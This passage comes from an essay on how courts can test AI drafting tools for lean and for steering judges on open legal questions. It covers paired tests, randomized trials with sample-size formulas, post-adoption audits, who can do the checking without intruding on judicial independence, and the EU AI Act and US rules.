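In a paired test, the court runs the same case through the tool twice, changing one legally irrelevant feature. The scooter case would need at least four such pairs, plus one pair in which the answer should change.

| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | The rider's name suggests a different sex or ethnic background | Same result |
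| Order of briefs | The rider's brief comes before the city's | Same result |
| Wording of the prompt | "Does the ban cover scooters?" becomes "Are scooters outside the ban?" | Same result |
| Asking side | The user says the fine should stand, then says it should fall | Same result |
| The law | The ordinance defines "vehicle" to include scooters, then to exclude them | Opposite result |

The test includes the last pair because a tool that upheld every fine would pass the other four. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a similar check that keeps the facts of a case fixed, replaces the legal authority and records whether the verdict changes. Two authorities can properly lead to the same verdict, so its cleaner measure uses only cases where the verdict should change.

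Courts can build the pairs from their own closed cases. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did this with real judgments, changing the sentences that mention a feature and leaving nearly everything else alone. It submitted each version as a separate query so that the model could not compare them. The paper also separates bias from inaccuracy. Suppose the real prison term was 24 months, and a tool suggests 26 months for a man and 22 for a woman. Both suggestions are two months off, so an accuracy score would treat them as equally good.

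Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, the court also needs to know how often rerunning an identical prompt changes the result. If swapping the order of the briefs changes the winner in 25 of 100 cases, but rerunning the prompt changes it in 18, the order probably accounts for only about seven of the changes.

A court that looks only at the average result can miss these changes. In the tests by Suttle and Lillis, GPT-5 nano changed its answer more than half the time when the parties' order changed, yet it sided with the party listed first 51 percent of the time, which is close to an even split.

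A court can use paired tests without knowing the right answer. It only has to agree that the feature being changed is irrelevant, which is easy for a name and harder for something like a defendant's remorse. But these tests miss any preference that stays the same in both versions. A tool that always favors cities would pass, because changing the rider's name or the order of the briefs wouldn't change its answer.

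### Open and settled questions

To find that kind of preference, the court needs a set of questions it has already sorted into open and settled. It can use the same set to test the tool's flags by measuring the share of open questions the tool fails to flag (the missed-flag rate) and the share of settled questions it flags (the false-flag rate).

A short demonstration can't establish that a tool rarely misses open questions. If a vendor shows a court 30 open questions and the tool flags all of them, it could still miss nearly 10 percent of such questions in general.

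Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published their 500 questions from divided appeals and the code that produced them. These would be a convenient start, but vendors can train on them too. The case summaries in the questions may also be slanted. An OpenAI model wrote them, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that summarizing a case in five paragraphs might have favored one side. A court would do better to write at least some questions itself and keep them private.

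The court should also test the finished product as its clerks would use it, because vendors disclose little about how their products work. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes, for example, that LexisNexis gives few technical details about its AI tool for comparing the laws of all fifty states. Test results for the underlying model may not carry over to the product. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked three models survey questions about policy before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Most of the raw models' answers were near the political center, but all three models moved clearly to the left after the training.

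### Measuring the lean

Suppose the court collects 100 open legal questions from disputes between cities and residents, and the tool drafts in the city's favor on 64 of them. Whether that shows a lean, and in which direction, depends on the baseline the court compares it with.

| Reference | Share for the city | Lean of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | 50% | 14 points toward the city |
| The court's own past rulings | 55% | 9 points toward the city |
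| A panel of lawyers | 48% | 16 points toward the city |
| A neighboring court's past rulings | 70% | 6 points toward the resident |

These figures are invented, but courts and panels can easily differ this much. The 64 also has a margin of error of about nine points, so the court could not be confident that the tool differs from the court's own past rulings.

Flags and summaries don't name a winner, so the court can't count outcomes. It could instead remove any recommendation from the text and ask readers to guess which side the writer preferred. If 70 percent guess the same side, the text probably isn't neutral. The readers should not know which tool wrote the text. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes a version of this test for politics. It used 556 sets of prompts, and the prompts within each set differed only in the political side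 or demographic group. Two models from unaffiliated vendors scored the answers with the source hidden.

### Why no reference is neutral

Using an even split as the reference assumes that the arguments for each side are equally good across the whole set, but the law sometimes favors one side when there is doubt. For example, a tool that drafted in favor of policyholders on 70 percent of ambiguous insurance terms might just be applying the rule that courts read such terms against the insurer.

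Past rulings reflect both the preferences of the judges who made them and which disputes people could afford to take to court. Koenecke and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a tool trained on biased rulings influences new rulings that later become training data. A court should finalize the reference set before adopting a tool, because the court's later rulings will be partly a product of that tool.

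The judgments of a panel of lawyers depend on who picks the panel. Lawyers who defend cities and lawyers who represent tenants would probably disagree about many of the 100 questions, and someone would have to decide what makes a panel balanced.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with several groups of people and found that the results depended heavily on the group. Most models looked moderate compared with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026, but every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with a national sample of voters. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a neutral point, which they say nobody has defined well. Posner and Saran similarly found that GPT-4o ruled much like law students and quite unlike federal judges.

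*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of, which avoids choosing a reference. A court could adapt this by asking a lawyer for cities and a lawyer for residents whether each flag treats their side fairly. Complete approval is unlikely, since average approval from each side in that study rarely exceeded 0.70, where 1 is full approval. This test suits flags better than drafts, because the losing side's lawyer will rarely approve of a ruling.

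The most practical course is to choose two or three references in advance and publish the tool's lean measured against each. If the tool favors cities on every reference, the court has good reason to worry. If the direction of the lean changes between references, as in the table, the result depends as much on the references as on the tool.

### Randomizing what chambers see

To measure steering, a court can randomly assign chambers to see an ordinary draft, a draft with flags or no draft, and then compare their rulings. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, run by Mehmood and colleagues, shows that a judiciary can assign judges to AI tools at random. The calculation is simple:

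steering effect = share of rulings for one side with the draft − share without it

If the city wins 55 percent of open questions in chambers that use drafts and 50 percent in chambers that don't, the steering effect is five percentage points toward the city. Comparing ordinary drafts with flagged ones shows whether the flags reduce that effect.

Someone outside these chambers has to identify the open questions before anyone sees a draft. If each chambers identified its own, those whose drafts came with flags would notice more of them, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

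The steering effect can be zero even when drafts change many rulings. In the earlier example, evenly divided drafts changed the minds of ten of the 200 judges, but the city still won 100 cases. To detect such changes, the court can have the tool write a draft in every case, hide it from the comparison group, and compare how often rulings match the drafts in each group. In the example, 50 percent would match when judges did not see the draft and 55 percent when they did. The Dane County bail researchers made a similar comparison with risk scores.

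The court also has to decide whether to randomize cases or chambers. If each judge sees drafts in only some cases, the trial may understate the drafts' effect, as Raji and Liu suspect happened with the Dane County scores. They point to a design from economics in which groups receive different amounts of a treatment. Some chambers could see drafts in every case, some in half and some in none.

### How many rulings a trial needs

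Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. For results near 50 percent, the approximate number of rulings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ d²

Here d is the shift the court wants to detect, written as a fraction, and 0.25 is the variance of a two-way result at 50 percent (0.5 × 0.5). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a tool with no effect will appear to have one in 5 percent of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so a trial will detect a real shift of that size four times out of five.

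Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent would take about 1,570 rulings in each group (7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025). Detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many.

| Shift the court wants to detect | Rulings needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | about 6,270 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 100 |

The first row matters for testing flags, because if drafts shift rulings by five points and flags halve that shift, the trial has to detect a 2.5-point difference between ordinary and flagged drafts.

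These numbers hold only if rulings are independent, but one judge's rulings tend to resemble each other. If the court randomizes chambers, it has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rulings per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between judges. With 20 rulings per judge and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and detecting a five-point shift would take about 3,060 rulings from about 153 judges in each group.

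A small court can't do this alone. Ten judges who each decide 20 open questions a year produce 200 rulings. Even ignoring the multiplier, a two-group trial of a five-point shift would take them nearly 16 years, and the vendor would replace the model many times before the trial ended. In one year, with 100 rulings in each group, they could reliably detect only a shift of about 20 points. If they found no difference, the true effect could still be as large as 14 points in either direction, so the court shouldn't announce that the tool is neutral. Several courts could run the same trial and combine their results, but they would all need to use the same version of the tool.

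### A cheaper test for small courts

A small court could instead estimate how strongly drafts pull judges and combine that with the lean. Call the pull c, the share of judges who would have ruled the other way but adopt the draft's answer. If the tool drafts for the city in a share d of cases, and judges would rule for the city in a share p without it, then:

steering effect = c × (d − p)

The part in parentheses is the lean, measured against the judges' unaided rulings. Those rulings are no more neutral than any other reference, but they are the right one for predicting what the tool will change. In the earlier example, where the tool drafted for the city 90 percent of the time, the steering effect is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5), or four percentage points, which matches the rise from 100 to 108 wins. The formula assumes that drafts for both sides are equally persuasive and that no judge reacts against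 a draft.

A court could use a training day to measure how much a tool's drafts sway judges. Each judge would decide a dozen short hypothetical cases between a city and a resident, each with a draft for one side, chosen at random. If the city wins 55 percent of the time with a city draft and 45 percent with a resident's draft, the drafts shift outcomes by 10 percentage points. Detecting a shift that size would take about 390 rulings with each kind of draft, which roughly 65 judges could produce in a day. Chambers should not do this with real cases, because a random draft would put one party at a disadvantage for no reason. The effect may differ in real cases, since judges may be more easily led, or more careful, when nothing depends on the answer.

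A trial of outcomes can also miss a real effect. By the formula, a pull of 10 percent and a lean of ten points produce a steering effect of one point, and a trial would need about 39,200 rulings in each group to detect it. In a state that decides 10,000 open questions a year, that effect still amounts to 100 cases a year.

### Checks after the court adopts a tool

If the court keeps the tool's drafts, it can compare them with the signed rulings. Suppose judges rule for the side the draft favored on 85 percent of open questions. This could mean that judges defer to the tool or that the tool predicts their rulings well. To help distinguish the two, the court can run the tool on similar cases that its judges decided before they had it, with those rulings removed from the search. If the tool matches only 70 percent of them, the 15-point gap suggests that the tool influences judges, although the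 older cases may differ in other ways.

If judges record a provisional view before they see the draft, the court can also count how many later moved toward it and how many moved away. These records show how a judge's thinking changed, so it matters who may hold them.

When the vendor changes the model behind the tool, the court should run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases before switching. A newer model can be worse on some measures. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o.

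If the court uses a language model to grade the drafts, the grader can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new grader on a fixed set of items before relying on it. If the new grader is only harsher or more lenient overall, the court can adjust its scores. If it ranks the items differently, the court has to grade the old drafts again. If it can no longer tell good items from bad ones, it is unusable. For drafts that end in a clear result, a clerk can avoid the problem by recording which party wins.

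**Convergence between chambers.** If many judges use the same tool, their rulings on open questions may become more alike. A court that assigns cases at random can compare how much the judges' results differed before and after they adopted the tool. Suppose the city's win rate used to range from 35 to 65 percent across ten judges and now ranges from 48 to 56 percent. With 40 rulings per judge, chance alone would typically put a judge's rate about eight points from the average, so the new range is suspiciously narrow.

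Convergence can be good, because people whose cases are alike should get the same answer. But an appeal court normally produces it by publishing a decision that lawyers can criticize and a higher court can reverse. A court that finds convergence should check whether its judges have moved toward the tool's usual answer. If they have, it could openly put the question before an appeal court, where the law allows, so that the tool's usual answer does not become the rule by default.

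### What existing evaluations measure

Most published evaluations of legal AI score accuracy, which requires a right answer. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions, using answers the products gave in July 2025. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. Lawyers and law librarians used reference answers from law firms to help them grade the anonymized answers on accuracy, sources and presentation. None of these criteria measures which side an answer favored. If the law was unsettled and the reference answer took one side, a defensible answer for the other side could have lost marks.

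Vals AI did not show vendors the questions in advance, which is good practice for a court too. But it lets vendors withdraw their products before publication, so the published results could overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

Other evaluations have the same limit. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.56 percent, on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which ranks models on legal reasoning tasks. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. A tool could do well on both measures and still draft in the city's favor whenever the law allowed either outcome.

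In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had written them. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that the AI answers won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is a reason to test whether a tool steers judges on open legal questions, since they may be more likely to adopt a draft that experts find convincing.

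Evaluations of political slant come closer to measuring lean. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness that used thousands of prompts, written in pairs from opposing sides, on hundreds of political positions. Anthropic conceded that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias," according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also used opposed prompts, but it scored how consistent the answers were in sentiment and helpfulness. The two tests rank the same models differently, based on the Anthropic scores reported by Fortune (2025).

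| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 62.7% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 64.7% |

GPT-5 has the lowest score of the three on one test and the highest on the other, so a vendor that advertises a high neutrality score tells a court little unless it also explains the test. Consistency scores fell to 43.0 percent with GPT-5.2 and recovered to 57.2 percent with GPT-5.5, which is a good reason to rerun old cases after every update.

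*Polistemics* (2026), which tested models as sources of information about German and Dutch elections, offers the most suggestive evidence for open legal questions. With good information, the models treated the German parties about equally, with scores of 94 to 99 percent. The gaps between parties grew when the information was contradictory, vague or missing. The largest gap came when the relevant information was missing: Qwen, a Chinese model, scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a German left-wing party, than on the others. Most of the gaps came from how faithfully the models reported the sources and conveyed uncertainty, and little came from biased language. If drafting tools behave the same way, a tool could pass every test on settled questions and still treat litigants unequally on open ones, and a check for slanted wording would probably miss it.

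Only a few evaluations measure how a tool's output affects the person who reads it. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters discussed a policy issue with a model. A model told to argue for one side moved voters' views by more than ten percentage points compared with a model without that instruction. Models without the instruction had no detectable effect, although the same research had found that they leaned toward one side. This is good evidence that a court can't conclude that a tool pushes its users toward one side just because its output leans that way. But discussing policy with a model differs from receiving a finished draft that a busy judge can sign, and the experiments with slanted writing assistants did find that people's views moved.

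None of these evaluations measures steering on open legal questions, and neither do the JudgeGPT trial or the tests by Suttle and Lillis.

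## Who can do the checking without intruding on the judge's independence?

Some of these tests need records of a judge's deliberations. To learn whether judges adopt a tool's drafts, someone has to see the drafts, and sometimes the prompts and the judge's first view of the case. Courts keep these records confidential so that a judge can try out an argument and drop it without having to explain herself. For example, a judge who asks a tool for the best case for the city may only be testing her own leaning toward the scooter rider, but the prompt would look like bias if the log leaked.

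Judges must also be free from pressure over how they decide particular cases. If an official can see which drafts a judge rejected, he can ask her why. She may start accepting drafts to avoid the question, and a check meant to detect whether the tool steers judges would then itself push her toward the tool's drafts.

Leaving the tools unchecked doesn't protect independence either. A vendor whose product drafts rulings in favor of cities 90 percent of the time is also an outside influence on judges, and a harder one to notice than an official asking questions.

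### Testing the tool and reviewing the judge

A court can avoid much of this conflict by examining what the tool does across many cases rather than what a judge did in one. Some tests reveal much more about a judge's work than others.

| Test | Records it needs | What the records reveal about a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests and flag error rates | Closed cases and the tool's answers | Nothing |
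| Lean against a reference | The tool's drafts on test questions | Nothing |
| Pull of drafts, measured on a training day | Judges' answers to invented cases | How she responds to drafts, though not in a real case |
| Randomized trial | Which chambers saw drafts, and their public rulings | Little, if codes replace names |
| Match between drafts and rulings | Drafts from real cases | Which drafts she followed |
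| Movement from a provisional view | Her first view, the draft and the ruling | How she changed her mind |

The tests in the first three rows measure the tool's lean and the pull of its drafts, which is enough to estimate steering roughly without opening a live case file. The estimate may be wrong for real cases, so the later rows are useful too.

Software inside the court's own system could compare each draft with the signed ruling and release only totals. Totals can still reveal how often an individual judge followed the draft. If one report shows that ten judges followed the draft in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a second report leaves out one judge and shows 770 of 900, anyone can work out that the missing judge followed it in 80 of 100. In a court with two judges, each can calculate the other's figure from the total and her own.

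People outside the court would want such figures. Many American states elect judges, and an opponent could put "followed the computer 95 percent of the time" in an advertisement, although a high rate may only mean that the tool predicts the judge well. France addressed this kind of risk in 2019 by prohibiting the reuse of judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions.

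The distinction removes the conflict with judicial independence for checks of a tool's lean, and most of it for checks of steering in a large court. It helps little in a small court that wants to study real cases. It also doesn't help with a single judge who signs whatever the tool writes, because testing the tool would not identify her. That is a matter for judicial discipline, which has its own safeguards.

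### Seven possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court's own administration | Tools, files and often the logs | Usually little on testing | Chose the tool, and may manage judges' workload | Can stop using the tool |
| A judicial body across courts | Depends on the courts | Can hire specialists | Run by judges, but outside the court it tests | Can set rules where the law allows |
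| An outside laboratory | The product and public rulings | Strong on testing, weaker on local law | Good, unless vendors pay for the work | None |
| The vendor | The product and often the logs | Knows the product best | Poor | Can fix the tool |
| A regulator | Whatever the statute allows | Varies | Independent of vendors, but may be close to the government | Can order changes or impose fines |
| The parties | Their own case | Know that case well | Each side wants to win | Can object or appeal |
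| An appeal court | The record of one case | Strong on law | High | Can reverse, and can settle the question |

Court administrations differ widely in their ability to check AI tools. New Jersey's courts built their own tool on a commercial language model and run it inside the judiciary's systems, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. The tool had 11 users at its start in early 2025 and now has more than 2,000. An administration that runs its own tool this way holds the logs and could run every test in the first table. In Cook County, Illinois, Judge Nichole Patton told the same reporters that nobody knew whether the judges there were using AI. Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI platforms, as Law360 reported in June 2026.

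A judicial body that oversees many courts could pool enough rulings for a proper trial of a drafting tool, which few courts can manage alone. Brazil's National Council of Justice is the clearest model. Ferrari and colleagues attribute the wide use of AI in Brazil's courts to central leadership and a shared commitment to digital records, and contrast this with the fragmented system in the United States. But the council also promotes AI in the courts, so it would be checking tools it wants to succeed. A body strong enough to direct every court could also put pressure on judges.

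The nearest American equivalents are weak. Rodriguez, Schlegel and Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which had about 350 members by June 2026. It excludes vendors and lets judges ask each other questions, but it has no authority over courts. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told the Senate in 2025 that the federal judiciary's AI task force was considering a website where courts could share local uses and policies. Such a site could also carry test results.

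An outside laboratory can measure which way a tool leans without seeing anything confidential, but it needs permission. Software licenses sometimes forbid customers to publish test results, so a court has to secure the right to test and publish before it signs. The court could also require the vendor to announce model changes in advance and keep the old version running long enough for comparison. It could require the vendor to store prompts and drafts only on the court's systems, because otherwise the vendor may know more about how judges reach their decisions than any official the court would allow to see a case file.

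The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. A judicial body would choose the questions and publish the results, a laboratory would test the product on closed cases, and each court would use its own machines to compare drafts with rulings and share only the totals. No single checker would then have both a judge's records and power over her.

### Why appeal is a weak check

Appeal looks like the natural safeguard because it already exists and judges accept it. It works best on pure questions of law, which American appeal courts decide afresh. If a trial judge adopts a tool's reading of "vehicle" and the losing side appeals, three judges will decide the question for themselves, and their answer may settle it.

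The appeal court defers to the trial judge on many other decisions. It generally accepts her findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. On matters the law leaves to her discretion, such as many sentences, the admission of evidence or the amount of a fine, it usually asks only whether her choice was within a reasonable range. Suppose a city may collect "a just amount, up to $500," and a tool's suggestions raise the average fine from $150 to $250. Across 2,000 cases a year, people would pay $200,000 more. Each fine would be lawful, so no appeal would succeed. The evidence that a starting point sways judges is also strongest for amounts like these.

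Appeals have other limits as a check, even on questions of law. Few people will appeal a $150 fine. The tool's draft is not part of the record, so the appeal judges can't see that the trial judge started from it. They may uphold her result for reasons she never gave. If they use the same tool, its draft for them may lean the same way.

An appeal also concerns only one case, so it can't reveal a lean that is visible only across many. Even a perfect appeal court could not notice that a tool favored cities in 64 of 100 open cases unless someone brought it the count.

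### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates court AI directly. Its list of high-risk uses, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. *Recital 61* gives the reasons, which include possible bias, errors and opacity, and the effect on the right to a fair trial.

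Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, or only prepare for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories but are not final. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the Commission's examples for courts.

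| Tool | Treatment in the examples |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling or its reasons from the case file | High-risk |
| Reads the facts and suggests which precedents apply, and how | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not covered |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered |
| Adds plain-language search and summaries to a public case-law database | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judge's text without changing its content | Exempt |
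| Compares a finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt |

These categories are based on how close a tool comes to the decision, which is sensible but works imperfectly for open questions. A tool that produced the scooter flag would be high-risk, because it would read the facts and select rulings. A keyword search that returned the North District's ruling but missed the South District's would fall outside the rules, even though that omission could decide the case. The exemption for style editing also assumes that a tool can edit style without changing content, and the experiments on AI-improved social media posts give some reason to doubt that.

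Ordinary chatbots are harder to classify, because classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intends. According to DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, the draft guidelines in effect presume that broadly marketed chatbots have high-risk purposes unless the provider excludes those uses clearly and consistently in all its documents. An exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough if the marketing mentions legal research.

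For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the tool, and the deployer, here the court that uses it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. The Act does not require these logs to contain prompts or drafts, so a log showing only when the tool ran and which version was used might comply. Such a log would protect deliberations well but would be useless for measuring whether the tool steers judges.

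Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A judge can always reject a draft, so a court may think it already complies. The Act does not require a tool to show that a legal question is open, but a court could argue to its vendor that nobody can properly interpret a one-sided draft without that information.

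As deployers, courts will also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Public bodies must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment would be a natural place to record the tool's lean, although the Act doesn't mention lean.

The provision reprinted in myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8* gives supervision of court AI to national data protection authorities, or to other authorities that meet similar conditions, and forbids them to affect judges' independence. EU data protection law already bars these authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator can therefore examine the vendor's documents and tests, but probably not the drafts in a pending case. It is much less clear who may see a court's stored prompts after a case closes.

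None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, moved the date for uses such as court AI to December 2, 2027. Tools already on the market by then have longer if their design doesn't change significantly, and those intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, have until August 2, 2030. A court that buys a drafting tool in 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the duties apply.

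The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but not over AI for the administration of justice, which national authorities still supervise. Providers that claim an exemption must still register the tool and document their reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. Vendors and courts may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterward.

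Under one revised article, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the company behind the model, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A court that builds its own tool, as New Jersey did, would probably count as a provider in the EU and so could insist on such terms.

### The United States

American federal law has nothing comparable. Each district still sets its own AI policy, and Rodriguez described the result to Law360 as "basically 94 independent IT departments."

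The judiciary's national rulemaking concerns litigation. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, covers machine-generated opinion evidence that a party offers without an expert, so it would not apply to a judge's own use of AI even if adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving toward shelving their main project on AI rules, amid worries about burdening litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

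Congress has checked judges' use of AI by letter. After Senator Grassley wrote to Judges Neals and Wingate in October 2025, both explained how AI had entered their withdrawn rulings, something the parties had been unable to establish. The letters worked because the errors were already public and nobody defended them. A senator who asked a judge why her draft favored one side of an open question would come much closer to applying the political pressure that judicial independence is meant to prevent.

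No national rule requires chambers to keep prompts or drafts. By custom, a federal judge's working papers belong to the judge, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the courts. A judge can probably delete her prompts as freely as she throws away a marked-up draft, though the vendor may have kept a copy.

No published ruling appears to decide whether a litigant can obtain a judge's AI records, but courts have considered prompts written by lawyers and experts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California held that lawyers' prompts can be protected because they contain their "mental impressions," as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) explains. Experts get less protection. A May 2026 ruling treated an expert's prompts as part of the method she had to disclose, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules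 Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026).

A judge's prompts resemble the lawyer's more than the expert's, since they show what she was thinking and nobody will cross-examine her. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that a judge can't be questioned about her mental processes. A litigant who asked for her prompts would very likely lose. A misconduct complaint would not help much either, because complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling are dismissed under the federal procedure.

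The case for this protection is much weaker for facts about the tool. The product a court uses, its version, its standing instructions and its test scores are not any judge's thoughts, and a court could publish them all without disclosing any prompts.

### Should the parties know?

Under the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, a judge may consult her own staff without telling anyone. If she wants written advice on the law from an outside expert, she must tell the parties whom she is consulting and on what subject, and let them respond. A drafting tool resembles a clerk because it works privately on the judge's instructions, but it also resembles an outside expert because a company with its own interests shaped how it answers.

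The best argument for telling the parties is their right to answer. Suppose a rider argues only that she was pushing her scooter, and the city argues only that she was riding it. The tool drafts a ruling that upholds the fine either way, because the ordinance forbids "taking" a vehicle into the park and pushing a scooter can count as taking it. Neither side has argued this, and the rider might have a good reply, such as that under this reading a parent would be fined for carrying a toy car. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the US Supreme Court threw out an appeals court's ruling because the panel had built the case around its own theory. French civil procedure requires judges to invite the parties' comments before relying on a legal point the judges raised themselves.

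The parties can also do the checking, since a lawyer who learns that a tool researched a point has a reason to look for any ruling it missed. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, which seems to include litigants. In some cases, Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role.

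Opponents of disclosing AI use compare the tools to clerks. Re (2024) observes in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that judges already ratify reasoning that anonymous clerks wrote, and nobody tells the losing party which clerk drafted the ruling. AI is also now part of ordinary legal research services, so a notice might appear on nearly every ruling, and readers would learn nothing from it. Losing parties would have a new ground for complaint even where the tool had changed nothing, and some judges would give up useful searches for contrary authority or not mention them.

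Re also worries that readers who know a tool can write a persuasive opinion for either side may stop treating the reasons as evidence that the result is right. Hiding the use of AI would do little to prevent this, since people will assume that judges use it whether or not a notice appears. He also suggests that courts might renounce AI writing partly to avoid being regulated. Courts would give up a lot by doing so, when a judicial body could test the tools itself and keep outside regulators away.

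The clerk comparison is a good argument against requiring a notice that merely reports the use of AI. It does not address the rider's complaint, which would be just as strong if a clerk had thought of the argument about pushing. Before basing a ruling on a reading that neither side argued, the judge should therefore describe it and let both sides respond, but should not have to say where it came from. This protects the rider and keeps the judge's prompts private.

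A notice adds less when both readings were already in the briefs, because the parties have had a chance to argue them. Published test results could still help the parties. If the court has reported that its tool tends to favor cities, the rider's lawyer can ask the judge, before the decision, to look closely at the South District's ruling.
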